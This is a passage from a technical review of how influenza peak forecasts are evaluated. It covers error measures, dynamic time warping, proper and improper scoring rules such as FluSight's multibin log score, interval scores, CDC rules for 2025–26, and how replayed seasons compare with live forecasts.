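Yang and colleagues suggested that future models treat each strain separately. A model could then assume a different number of susceptible people at the start of a second outbreak, although it would still need data on which strain was spreading.

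More flexible models also have trouble with repeated outbreaks. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* tested a version of the SIRS model in which neural networks set the rates of infection, recovery and loss of immunity. The model forecast artificial SIRS epidemics accurately but failed on real ILI data with several waves. Case numbers alone could not show whether changes in immunity, the season or something else had caused each wave.

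### Fixed horizons

RMS error is more informative when researchers calculate it separately for each forecast horizon, such as one week or four weeks ahead. If they combine all the weeks, the result depends on how much of the quiet season they include. If the late forecast in the example also covered 20 quiet weeks and predicted them perfectly, its RMS error would fall from 24.6 to 12.5. In Yang and colleagues' design, the first forecast covered about 49 weeks and the last covered only 24, most of which came after the influenza season.

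*EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of epidemic data for testing forecasting models, reports RMS error, mean absolute error and two scaled versions of the latter over short, medium and long horizons. All four compare each week's predicted value with that week's observed value, so a curve that is one week late still has large errors.

Fixed horizons can also make it look as if a method predicted the peak when it did not. Suppose a forecaster always predicts that next week's value will equal this week's. These one-week-ahead forecasts, joined together, produce the late curve in the example. Its highest point is one week after the observed peak, which counts as a hit, but the forecaster never predicted a decline.

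Tabataba and colleagues joined one-week-ahead forecasts into a curve to compare six methods visually. Such a curve is useful for checking short-range accuracy, but the predicted peak should come from a single forecast of the whole season.

### Dividing by the size of the season

To compare errors across large and small seasons, an evaluator can divide the squared error by the variance of the observed values. In the example, this gives 0.72 for the half-height forecast, 1.00 for the flat line, 1.15 for the late forecast and 2.88 for the double-height forecast. A value above 1 means that the forecast had a larger error than a flat line at the season's average.

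Another approach is to divide a forecast's error by that of a simple reference forecast. Lauer and colleagues recommend one such ratio, the relative mean absolute error. A value of 0.9 means the forecast's average error was 10% smaller than the reference's. *EpiCastBench* includes a similar measure, which divides the error by the average week-to-week change in the data before the forecast.

These adjustments make different seasons easier to compare, but they do not change the ranking of forecasts for the same season. The evaluator divides every error by the same number, so all four forecasts in the example keep their ranks, and the flat line still beats the late forecast.

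### Using logarithms

Taking logarithms before calculating the error changes how the forecasts rank. The late, double-height and half-height forecasts are wrong by a factor of two in every week, so each has an RMS error of ln 2, or 0.69. The flat line has an error of 0.76, so it ranks last.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for scoring forecasts on the logarithms of case counts because epidemics grow by multiplication. Suppose there are 100 cases now and they grow at a rate of 0.3 per week, reaching 332 after four weeks. A forecaster who expects a rate of 0.2 will predict 223 cases, which is 109 too low. One who expects 0.4 will predict 495, which is 163 too high. Both were wrong about the growth rate by 0.1 per week, so over four weeks both errors are 0.4 on the natural logarithmic scale.

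Bosse and colleagues tested the approach on COVID-19 forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams. They added 1 to each value before taking logarithms because zero has no logarithm. Scoring on the log scale changed the rankings of the models. It penalized forecasts relatively more for missing the start of an increase and less for missing the decline after a peak.

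The smaller penalty for missing the decline is a disadvantage for anyone interested in the peak, because a forecaster who does so has not recognized that the peak has passed. Logarithms also do not solve the timing problem. If the forecast in the example is two weeks late, its error on the logarithmic scale is 1.28, compared with 0.76 for the flat line. Bosse and colleagues recommend using logarithmic scores alongside ordinary ones.

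### Comparing curves after shifting them

Some measures allow one curve to move in time before comparing it with the other. Dynamic time warping, the best known, stretches or compresses parts of the two curves to find the closest match. It pairs each value with at least one value in the other curve and keeps the pairs in order.

In the example, dynamic time warping can match the late forecast's 80, 40s and 20s to the same values in the observed data, so only the two ends fail to match. The total distance is 15 for the late forecast, compared with 50 for half height, 100 for double height and 131 for the flat line.

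This is close to what a reader would judge by eye, and several recent studies use the method for similar reasons. *BrainDyn* (2026), a study of brain signals, uses it because a slightly shifted forecast can have a large squared error despite having almost the right shape. *A Dataset of Dengue Hospitalizations in Brazil (1999 to 2021)* (2026) uses it to compare epidemic curves that may be shifted in time. It also reports a normalized version, because the unnormalized distance has no upper limit and depends on the length of the series.

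But dynamic time warping can understate timing errors. In a long enough season, a copy of the epidemic curve shifted ten weeks later could score almost zero distance from the original, because the method can stretch the quiet weeks before and after the epidemic. An evaluator of peak forecasts would have to limit the shift or penalize it.

Berkane and Majumder (2026), in *EpiCurveBench*, developed a measure with such a penalty to test how well AI models read numbers from images of epidemic curves. An extracted curve can be correct apart from a shift of one day, so their measure, EpiCurveSimilarity, lets the evaluator skip values in either curve but penalizes each skip. Higher similarity went with smaller errors in the timing of the peak (rank correlation −0.51). For dynamic time warping, the correlation was only −0.15. Dynamic time warping does not penalize missing data, so it can give a good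 score to a curve that stops after a few points.

The measure would need different settings for forecasts, because it treats any difference greater than 1% of the vertical range as a complete mismatch. That is reasonable for reading a chart but far too strict for predicting an epidemic. The late forecast in the example would score 75%, since six of its seven values match after a one-week shift. A forecast that had the right peak week but was 10% too high throughout would score 0%, the same as the flat line.

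### Comparing shapes

Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing the shape of each four-week forecast with the shape of the observed curve. They defined six basic shapes, including a surge, a steady increase, a flat line and the decline after a peak, and measured how closely the forecast and the observed values resembled each one. The score compares these two sets of measurements and runs from −1 to 1. Doubling a forecast's height hardly changes the score unless the curve is nearly flat.

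A test of the method on COVID-19 forecasts for US states compared two ways of combining forecasts from many teams. The first takes the average or median of the predicted numbers, then measures the shape of the result. The second measures the shape of each team's forecast, then averages those measurements. When the trend in cases was changing, the first scored −0.03 and the second 0.42. Some teams had apparently foreseen the changes, but combining their numbers hid them. Averaging curves that peak in different weeks causes a similar problem.

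The method handles errors in height better than errors in timing. In the four weeks starting one week before the example's peak, the observed values are 40, 80, 40 and 20, and the late forecast gives 20, 40, 80 and 40. The correlation between them is −0.05. Over such a short period, a one-week shift makes the two shapes look unrelated, even though the forecast counts as a hit.

### Measuring timing and height separately

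The simplest solution is to measure the shift and the difference in height separately. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) describes variation between simulated epidemics in this way. If I(t) is the original curve, the changed curve is

a × I(t − Δt)

where a changes the height and Δt moves the curve in time. In the example, the late forecast has a = 1 and Δt = 1 week. The double-height forecast has a = 2 and no shift, and the half-height one has a = 0.5 and no shift. The flat line does not fit the formula, which correctly shows that its problem is neither timing nor height alone.

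An evaluator can estimate the shift between two real curves by moving one of them by different numbers of weeks and finding the shift that gives the highest correlation. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how equally accurate models can produce different forecasts, divides the size of this shift by the largest one allowed, giving a distance between 0 and 1. With a limit of four weeks, a forecast one week late would have a distance of 0.25. Like the absolute error in weeks, this distance does not show whether the forecast was early or late.

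RMS error uses the whole curve, so it is less sensitive than the peak week to one noisy observation. The two measures can disagree when a season has several peaks. The forecast with the lowest RMS error may time the first outbreak correctly but wrongly make it larger than the second, which puts the predicted peak in the wrong week.

Measuring timing and height separately can also show that some methods predict one better than the other. Tabataba and colleagues compared six versions of one influenza model in New England in 2013–14. Averaged over several kinds of error, version 4 ranked first for the height of the peak but fourth for its timing, while version 5 ranked first for timing and shared fourth place for height. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* reported the predicted date and height separately at one month, two weeks and one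 week before the peak. At one hospital, the predicted date varied little but the height varied more, so managers there could have been more confident about when to add staff than about how many to add.

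## How should probabilities for the peak week be scored?

Hit rates and RMS error apply to forecasts that name one week or predict one curve. FluSight teams instead give each week of the season a probability of being the peak. A scoring rule combines these probabilities with the observed peak week to produce a single score.

### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the observed peak week. If y is that week and p<sub>y</sub> is its forecast probability, then

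Log score = ln(p<sub>y</sub>)

In the invented season from the first section, a forecaster working from week 50 gave probabilities of 0.15 to week 52, 0.30 to week 1, 0.40 to week 2 and 0.15 to week 3. The peak came in week 1, so the score is ln(0.30) = −1.20. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who gave week 1 a probability of 1 would get the best possible score, 0, and one who gave it 0.10 would score −2.30. The score does not depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other weeks.

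Evaluators average log scores over many forecasts, then often take the exponential of the average to convert it back into a probability. FluSight researchers call the result skill. For example, a score of −0.5 corresponds to about 61%, and −1.0 to 37% (Pei and Shaman, 2020, *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting*).

Skill is a geometric average, so low probabilities pull it down sharply. A forecaster who gave the actual peak week 90% in one season and 10% in another has an ordinary average of 50% but a skill of 30%. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) also interprets differences in average score as gambling profits. If method A's average is 0.1 higher than method B's, a gambler who bet according to A's probabilities at prices set by B's would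 typically turn each dollar into about $1.11.

### Why honesty pays under the log score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The log score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak has a 70% chance of coming in week 1 and a 30% chance in week 2. Reporting those numbers gives an expected score of 0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3) = −0.61. Exaggerating to 90% and 10% gives 0.7 × ln(0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.1) = −0.76. Exaggerating raises the score a little if the peak comes in week 1 but lowers it much more if the peak comes in week 2.

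The same is true for any number of weeks. If the forecaster believes the probabilities p<sub>t</sub> but reports q<sub>t</sub>, the expected loss from misreporting is

Σ p<sub>t</sub> · ln(p<sub>t</sub>/q<sub>t</sub>)

This sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

Propriety matters when researchers tune a computer model, even though the model has no beliefs to misreport. If they choose the settings that score best under an improper rule, the model's probabilities may be systematically wrong.

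### The multibin score

Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a different version, the multibin log score. For the peak week, it adds the probabilities of the weeks on either side before taking the logarithm:

Multibin log score = ln(p<sub>y−1</sub> + p<sub>y</sub> + p<sub>y+1</sub>)

Adding the probabilities for the peak week and the weeks on either side gives probability forecasts the same one-week tolerance as single predictions. In the invented season, weeks 52, 1 and 2 had a combined probability of 0.85, so the forecast scores −0.16 instead of −1.20.

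CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an early version of the rules, also covered some special cases. If the peak came in the first or last week on the list, CDC added up the probabilities for the first three or last three weeks. If several weeks tied for the peak, it counted the probabilities for all of them and their neighboring weeks. In a season with tied peaks in weeks 4, 5 and 7, like the one in the New York region in 2025, a forecaster would have received credit for any probability placed on weeks 3 through 8.

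For the 2015–16 season, CDC scored every quantity that teams forecast by counting the probability given to the correct category and to the one on each side of it (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*). Later exercises kept the one-week margin for timing and used a margin of half a percentage point for peak intensity and weekly ILI.

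Multibin scores are never lower than ordinary log scores for the same forecasts, and are usually higher. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over 12 weeks has a skill of 8% under the log score. Under the multibin score, the skill is 25% unless the peak comes in the first or last of those weeks. A team's average score could therefore fall sharply between 2018–19 and 2019–20 without any change in its forecasts.

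### How misreporting could raise a score

The multibin score is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that weeks 5, 6 and 7 each have a one-in-three chance of being the peak. The table compares reporting that belief with claiming to be certain of week 6.

| Observed peak | Multibin, honest | Multibin, certain of week 6 | Log score, honest | Log score, certain of week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
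| Week 5 | −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | −∞ |
| Week 6 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Week 7 | −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | −∞ |
| Expected | −0.27 | 0 | −1.10 | −∞ |

Under the multibin score, a forecaster who claims false certainty scores the same as an honest one in one of the three cases and better in the other two. The same claim has a two-thirds chance of an infinitely bad log score.

The problem arises because the windows around neighboring weeks overlap. Probability placed on week 6 counts in full if the peak comes in week 5, 6 or 7, but probability placed on week 5 does not count if the peak comes in week 7. A forecaster therefore gains by moving probability toward the middle. Fixed, non-overlapping blocks of three weeks would avoid this incentive, but they would treat a peak just inside a block very differently from one just outside it.

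*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) describes the incentive more generally. Suppose we blur a forecast by replacing each week's probability with the average for that week and its two neighbors. The multibin score of the original forecast equals the ordinary log score of the blurred one plus ln 3. Because the log score is proper, forecasters want the blurred probabilities to match their beliefs, so the forecast they submit has to be sharper than those beliefs.

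The table shows three of Bracher's examples.

| Belief | Report with the best expected score | Expected score if honest | Expected score of the altered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 2 to 6: 8%, 25%, 33%, 25%, 8% | Weeks 3 to 5: 25%, 50%, 25% | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 17%, 17%, 33%, 17%, 17% | Week 3: 50%, week 5: 50% | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: 91%, week 5: 9% | −0.417 | −0.256 |

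In the second example, the forecaster considers week 4 twice as likely as any other week but scores best by giving it no probability. In the third, the forecaster expects the peak in week 2 but scores best by claiming to be almost certain of week 3. A hospital that took either forecast at face value would plan for the wrong weeks.

### The dispute over the multibin score

Bracher first raised this problem in a letter to the journal PNAS in 2019. The FluSight researchers had already mentioned in their own assessment of several seasons that the score was improper. They and Bracher disagreed about whether this mattered in practice.

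Bracher took the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016–17 and treated the submitted probabilities as the team's true beliefs. He then calculated the altered forecast with the best expected score for each week. The altered forecasts would have scored higher for all seven quantities in the exercise. For the peak week, the average score would have risen from −0.48 to −0.43, which corresponds to a rise in skill from 62% to 65%. The largest gain would have been for ILI one week ahead, where the average score would have risen from −0.30 to −0.19. Many of the altered forecasts had several spikes, even where the originals had only one peak.

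The test used real data, but the gain for the peak week came from only one team's forecasts of one national peak. A different peak could have produced a larger gain or a loss. The evidence from the examples that the incentive exists is therefore stronger than the evidence from the test of how much a team could have gained from it.

Nicholas Reich and seven colleagues replied in the same journal with *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, basing their case on usefulness to health officials. The FluSight assessment had argued that the multibin score measures "accuracy of practical significance". An official can understand the score as the probability that the forecaster gave to an acceptable range of weeks, whereas the probability of the exact week may look discouragingly low even for a good forecast.

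Supporters also argued that data revisions have little effect on the multibin score. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to weeks 4 to 7, and a revision moves the observed peak from week 5 to week 6. The multibin score stays at ln(0.8) = −0.22, but the log score falls from −0.92 to −1.20.

There is little sign that anyone exploited the score. Bracher strongly doubted that teams had done so on purpose but warned that they might do so by accident if they tuned their models to the official score. The FluSight Network, a group of teams that combined their forecasts, acknowledged in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* that the score could reward altered forecasts, but reported that it had not altered its own. Its members had optimized most of the individual models for the ordinary log score and used the multibin version only to combine them, which probably limited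 any distortion. Averaging can favor overconfident models, but it cannot give week 4 zero probability if every model gave that week some probability.

Brooks and colleagues, who competed in FluSight, used the ordinary log score to choose the weights in their combined forecast, partly because it is proper. They could still use the multibin score to present results, since the harm comes from using it to choose models or winners.

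FluSight switched to the ordinary log score for the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. Bracher and Reich later co-wrote *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which says the multibin score is easier for practitioners to interpret but counts its impropriety as a disadvantage.

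One way to keep a one-week tolerance without rewarding false reports is to take the three consecutive weeks to which the forecaster gave the highest total probability, and count a hit if the peak falls among them. An honest forecaster has the best chance of a hit, because the chosen weeks are then the three the forecaster considers most likely. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. In the example with weeks 5 to 7, a forecaster who reported 25%, 50% and 25% instead of a third for each week would be judged on the same three weeks and get the same result.

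*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to distributing limited medical resources. It scores forecasts by how much need would go unmet if officials used them to decide where to send supplies. The rankings can differ substantially from those under standard scores, so a measure of practical value may be worth reporting even when it is not the main score.

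### The cut-off at −10

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one forecast that gave the observed peak week no probability would ruin a team's average for good. FluSight prevented this by replacing any score below −10 with −10. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* writes the rule as

Score = max(−10, ln(p))

A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000. Under its early rules, CDC also gave −10 to missing forecasts and to incomplete ones, such as those whose probabilities added up to more than 1.1. A team that skipped a week therefore got the same score for that week as one that gave the actual outcome zero probability.

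The cut-off makes even the ordinary log score improper, as Bracher and colleagues point out. Once a week's probability is below 1 in 22,000, lowering it further doesn't reduce the score, so a forecaster might as well set it to zero and move the probability to other weeks. Because those weeks gain probability, the move raises the forecaster's expected score whenever they believe the week's probability is below about e<sup>−9</sup>, or 1 in 8,100.

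The effect is tiny for the peak week. Removing a week with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the expected score by about 0.00002. The multibin score creates a much larger incentive to misreport. *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge to assess skill*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, describes the log score as proper while using the same cut-off. That description is wrong, strictly speaking, but the cut-off probably had little effect on how teams behaved.

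Forecasters who estimate probabilities by counting simulations may give a week zero probability just by chance. With 1,000 simulations, the number that Pei and Shaman used, a week in which one simulation peaks has a probability of 0.001 and scores −6.9, while a week in which none peaks has a probability of zero and scores −10. Forecasters can avoid zeros by reserving a little probability for every week. Spreading 1% evenly over 33 weeks gives each week at least 0.0003, which scores −8.1, and lowers the score of an otherwise correct forecast by at most 0.01.

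### Giving credit for near misses

The log score treats all the probability placed on wrong weeks alike, whether those weeks are next to the peak or two months away. The ranked probability score takes the distance into account and is still proper. It compares cumulative probabilities:

Ranked probability score = Σ (P<sub>t</sub> − O<sub>t</sub>)²

P<sub>t</sub> is the forecast probability that the peak comes in week t or earlier. O<sub>t</sub> is 0 for weeks before the observed peak and 1 from the peak week onward. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The weeks must be in season order, so week 1 follows week 52.

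Forecast A, the one from the start of this section, gives a probability of 0.30 to week 1, when the invented season peaked. Forecast B also gives 0.30 to week 1 but puts the rest much later, with 0.15 on week 5, 0.40 on week 6 and 0.15 on week 7.

| Week | O | A: cumulative probability | A: squared difference | B: cumulative probability | B: squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |
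| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0.30 | 0.4900 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.30 | 0.4900 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.35 | | 2.29 |

Both forecasts have a log score of −1.20, but B's ranked probability score is more than six times as large, which is worse. B would also have been less useful to a hospital, because it put most of its probability on February.

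The score is proper because each row of the table is a separate forecast of whether the peak will come by that week, and reporting the true probability gives the smallest expected squared error in every row. In the earlier example with weeks 5, 6 and 7, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected score of 0.44, which is better than the 0.67 expected from claiming to be certain of week 6.

If a forecaster assigns 100% probability to one week, the ranked probability score equals the absolute error in weeks, so evaluators can compare single-week and probability forecasts on the same scale. A's score of 0.35 is better than the score of 1 for a forecaster who named only week 2, A's most probable week.

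However, credit for near misses can also make the ranked probability score lenient. The forecaster who named week 2 with complete certainty gave the real peak week no probability, yet would score 1, which is better than forecast B's 2.29. The log score would reverse that ranking, giving the certain forecast −10 after the cut-off and B −1.20. Bracher and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on how much harm different errors would do. The log score's severity may be appropriate if a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm, while the ranked probability score is closer to what planners need if they can cope with small errors in timing.

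### Scoring peak intensity

Peak intensity can take many more values than the peak week, especially when it is measured as a count of hospital admissions. Listing a probability for every possible count would be unwieldy, so teams submit quantiles instead. For example, the forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that the peak will be at or below the 0.95 quantile. Pairs of quantiles form prediction intervals, such as the 90% interval between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles.

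The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the observed value falls outside it. For an interval from l to u that should contain the observation y with probability 1 − α, the score is

- u − l, if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u), if y is above it

A very wide interval would avoid the penalty but score badly for its width. The penalty rises with the interval's stated probability, from 4 for each unit outside a 50% interval to 20 for each unit outside a 90% interval.

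The weighted interval score combines several intervals with the error of the median forecast, m:

Weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α<sub>k</sub>/2) × IS<sub>k</sub>] / (K + ½)

K is the number of intervals, and IS<sub>k</sub> is the interval score of the k-th one. Suppose the invented season's peak intensity turned out to be 6.8%, and a forecaster had predicted a median of 6.0%, a 50% interval from 5.5% to 6.5%, and a 90% interval from 4.8% to 7.6%.

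1. The median is wrong by 0.8, which contributes ½ × 0.8 = 0.40.
2. The 50% interval is 1.0 wide and misses by 0.3, so its score is 1.0 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Its weight is 0.25, and it contributes 0.55.
3. The 90% interval is 2.8 wide and contains the observation, so its score is 2.8. Its weight is 0.05, and it contributes 0.14.
4. The total is 1.09. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.44 percentage points.

A forecaster with the same median but a 50% interval from 5.9% to 6.1% and a 90% interval from 5.7% to 6.3% would score 0.67. The narrower intervals lower the score, but the penalties for missing the observation raise it by more. If both forecasters had given only the median, both would have scored 0.8, the absolute error.

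With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the ranked probability score to quantities that can take any value. It is also proper and takes distance into account. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, the first with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The log score slightly favored the first, at −9.37 against −9.69, because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. The weighted interval score, for which lower is better, favored the second, at 87.8 against 103.9. If the count had been hospital beds, a manager who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, which is closer to the 190 needed but still far too few.

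The score is in the units of the data, so large states and severe seasons can dominate an average. CDC therefore divides each model's score by that of a simple baseline model. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline has a value of 1, and lower values are better. CDC also reports coverage, the share of observations that fall inside the prediction intervals. Coverage for weekly admissions was lowest on December 30, 2023, around the peak. In their ten-season comparison, Hines and colleagues used the exponential of the log score for the ILI seasons and a relative weighted interval score, calculated on a logarithmic scale, for the hospital seasons, so the two sets of results are not on a common scale.

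### The rules for 2025–26

In the 2025–26 exercise, teams could forecast the probability that hospital admissions for influenza would peak in each week, for the whole country, each state, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. Every forecast was optional. CDC gave the peak week a lower priority than weekly admissions, emergency department visits and the direction of the trend, and gave the lowest priority to peak intensity, which teams forecast with quantiles.

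CDC planned to accept forecasts every Wednesday from November 19, 2025, to May 20, 2026, which makes 27 deadlines. Teams that thought the peak had passed could give a probability of 1 to the week with the highest count so far. If admissions in a state peaked in the last full week of December, 21 of the 27 deadlines would come after the peak week.

As with hit rates, those late forecasts can hide poor early ones. Suppose a team averages −1.5 on the six forecasts up to the peak and −0.02 on the 21 after it. Its skill is 22% for the first six but 71% over the whole season. FluSight's evaluations of the ILI seasons reduced this problem by averaging scores only over the relevant part of the season. For example, they excluded forecasts of the season's first week that were made once the start was clear.

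Even after the peak, it can be a mistake for a team to be completely certain of the peak week, because hospitals may send corrections. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance that a revision will move the peak to the following week. Under the log score with the cut-off, its expected score is −0.10 if it gives the current highest week a probability of 1, and −0.06 if it keeps 1% for the following week. CDC encouraged teams to allow for such uncertainty in the reported figures.

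Under CDC's early rules, when two or more weeks tied for the peak in a place, a wider range of weeks earned credit. CDC now leaves the peak-week forecasts for that place unscored. This avoids rewarding a forecaster for an unusually flat season, but it also excludes some of the seasons in which the peak was hardest to identify. Ties are most likely in small states, where low weekly admissions make it easier for two weeks to have the same count.

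## Do results from replayed seasons hold up in real time?

Most published hit rates for the peak week come from replayed seasons, in which researchers use surveillance figures that agencies have had months or years to complete. Forecasters working during a season use figures that arrive late, change after publication and are sometimes missing. Live forecasts show how much this difference affects accuracy, although they cover far fewer seasons than the replays.

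### What the final figures hide

CDC published ILI figures with a delay, so FluSight's "one week ahead" forecasts were for a week that had already ended when the teams made them, as the FluSight Network explained. Replays often also count lead time from the last week of data, so a hospital would have received less warning than the reported lead time.

Data revisions are harder to allow for than a fixed delay. The table shows how the ILI percentages for the invented season might have looked in three successive weekly data files.

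| Week | File ending in week 1 | File ending in week 2 | File ending in week 3 | Final figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 2 | | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | | | 5.1 | 5.0 |

A forecaster using the file that ended in week 2 would have seen the curve still rising, from 6.2% to 6.4%, but in the final figures it fell from 6.8% to 6.3%. A replay on the final figures would therefore include the start of the decline a week before a live forecaster could have seen it. This matters because the 64-country replays became much more accurate once they included the first week of decline.

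Late reports are a particular problem around Christmas. CDC warned on December 29 in *Groups Most Impacted* (2023), a page of emergency department data, that holiday delays might have affected the figures for the week ending December 23, and that trends might change once the missing reports came in. The peak came in December in three of the five seasons since the pandemic, so the first figures can be least reliable in the weeks that determine the peak.

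Some data never arrive on time. Hospitals did not have to report admissions between May 1 and October 31, 2024, according to San Diego County's *Respiratory Virus Surveillance Report* (2026), and this gap included the first weeks of the 2024–25 season. A federal shutdown then suspended CDC's surveillance systems and its weekly influenza report from October 1, 2025, as the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation (2025) told health departments. CDC has since published figures for that October, so a replay of the 2025–26 season that started in week 40 could use data that forecasters could not get from CDC at the time.

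### Replaying the figures as first published

Researchers can make a replay more realistic by saving the whole data file that an agency publishes each week. To replay a forecast from week 2, they use the file ending in week 2, which contains early figures for weeks 52 and 1, and then score the forecast against the final figures. Combining the first figure published for each week is not enough, because it leaves out revisions made before the forecast. In the table, this would put week 1 at 6.1%, although the agency had raised it to 6.2% by the time it published the figure for week 2.

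The largest study of this kind covers seven seasons, from 2010–11 to 2016–17. Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, compared 22 models, mostly from five research groups that took part in FluSight. They concluded that inaccuracies in the data available at the time were a major obstacle to forecasting. In some regions, reporting delays were associated with markedly less accurate forecasts, and forecasts were also worse when the data later underwent larger revisions.

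The delays may not have caused all of the difference. A region with few reporting clinics may have both large revisions and noisy data, and the noise would make the region harder to forecast even if every report arrived on time. A cleaner test would be to run the same model on both the first and the final figures and compare the scores.

The teams in Reich and colleagues' study made their forecasts for the seven seasons afterwards, trying to use only data that had been available in each forecast week. They could not always do so because they lacked the ILI figures as first published for the years before 2014–15, so the data for four of the seven seasons may include later revisions. Reich and colleagues describe the forecasts as real-time, but the FluSight Network, which built its ensemble from the same forecasts, calls the seasons retrospective.

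The Network also discouraged teams from adjusting their models to suit particular past seasons, and teams replaced submitted files only four times, to fix programming errors. But the modelers still knew how those seasons had turned out.

### Google Flu Trends as a yardstick

Early replays by Shaman and Karspeck, and later by Yang and colleagues, had a different weakness. They used Google Flu Trends both as data for the filter and to decide when each city had peaked. Google Flu Trends greatly overestimated illness in the winter of 2012–13, and Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

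An estimate that is double the true value every week still peaks in the right week, but an error that varies over time can move the peak. If news reports lead healthy people to search for flu symptoms, searches may peak in a different week from illness. A forecast that matched the search peak would be scored as correct against a search-based estimate, even though hospital visits peaked in another week.

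### The first live forecasts

Shaman and his colleagues at Columbia University tested their method live in 2012–13, with weekly forecasts for 108 US cities. They reported that 63% of their forecasts were accurate by week 52, before most of the cities had peaked. That is at least as good as one would expect from the replays. But they again measured accuracy against data that depended on Google Flu Trends, whose estimates were far too high that winter.

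The following winter, CDC ran its first forecasting challenge, the *Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge*, and judged forecasts against its own ILI data. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016) reported results for nine teams, which together submitted 13 national forecasts every two weeks. CDC required every team to use some form of internet data. Six used Twitter and five used Google Flu Trends, but an error in either could no longer affect the observed peak, because that came from CDC's data.

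ILI peaked in week 52, at 4.6% of visits. The table shows how many of the 13 forecasts predicted the peak to within a week, alongside the hit rates from the replays in 46 temperate countries at similar distances from the observed peak.

| Forecast due | Data available to | Distance from observed peak | Live hits | Hit rate in replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | Week 46 | 6 weeks before | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4.8% |
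| December 19 | Week 49 | 3 weeks before | 2 of 13 (15%) | 47.3% |
| January 2 | Week 51 | 1 week before | 2 of 13 (15%) | 53.6% |
| January 16 | Week 1 | 1 week after | 6 of 13 (46%) | 70.9% |
| January 30 | Week 3 | 3 weeks after | 11 of 13 (85%) | 80.2% (2 weeks after) |

The live forecasts were much less accurate than the replays in the three weeks before the peak and matched them only once the decline was well under way. By January 2, the peak week was over, but the available data ended with the week before it, and 11 of the 13 forecasts were still wrong. Most of the January 16 forecasts were also wrong, even though their data covered the peak. One forecast was still more than a week off on March 27, three months after the peak.

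This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between live forecasts and replays. All 13 live forecasts were of the same epidemic, and it peaked early. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, fewer than a quarter of US seasons peaked by the end of December, so any method that relied on past seasons would have expected a later peak. The median forecast on December 2 was for week 5, at the end of January. By December 19 it had moved to week 2 or 3 (the paper gives both). The replay results are averages over many countries and seasons, including ones with more typical peaks.

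Forecasts of the peak's height improved sooner. By January 16, 10 of the 13 were within one percentage point of the observed peak. This tolerance was generous, because it counted any forecast between 3.6% and 5.6% as correct, or about 22% either side of the true value.

Accuracy was only part of how CDC chose the winner. Three judges, two from CDC and one from a university, marked each entry as follows:

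- up to 65 points for the accuracy, timeliness and reliability of forecasts of the season's start, peak week and intensity
- up to 25 points for methodology, including how clearly the team presented its uncertainty
- up to 10 points for the geographic range of the data
- up to 50 bonus points for forecasts of the ten US health regions

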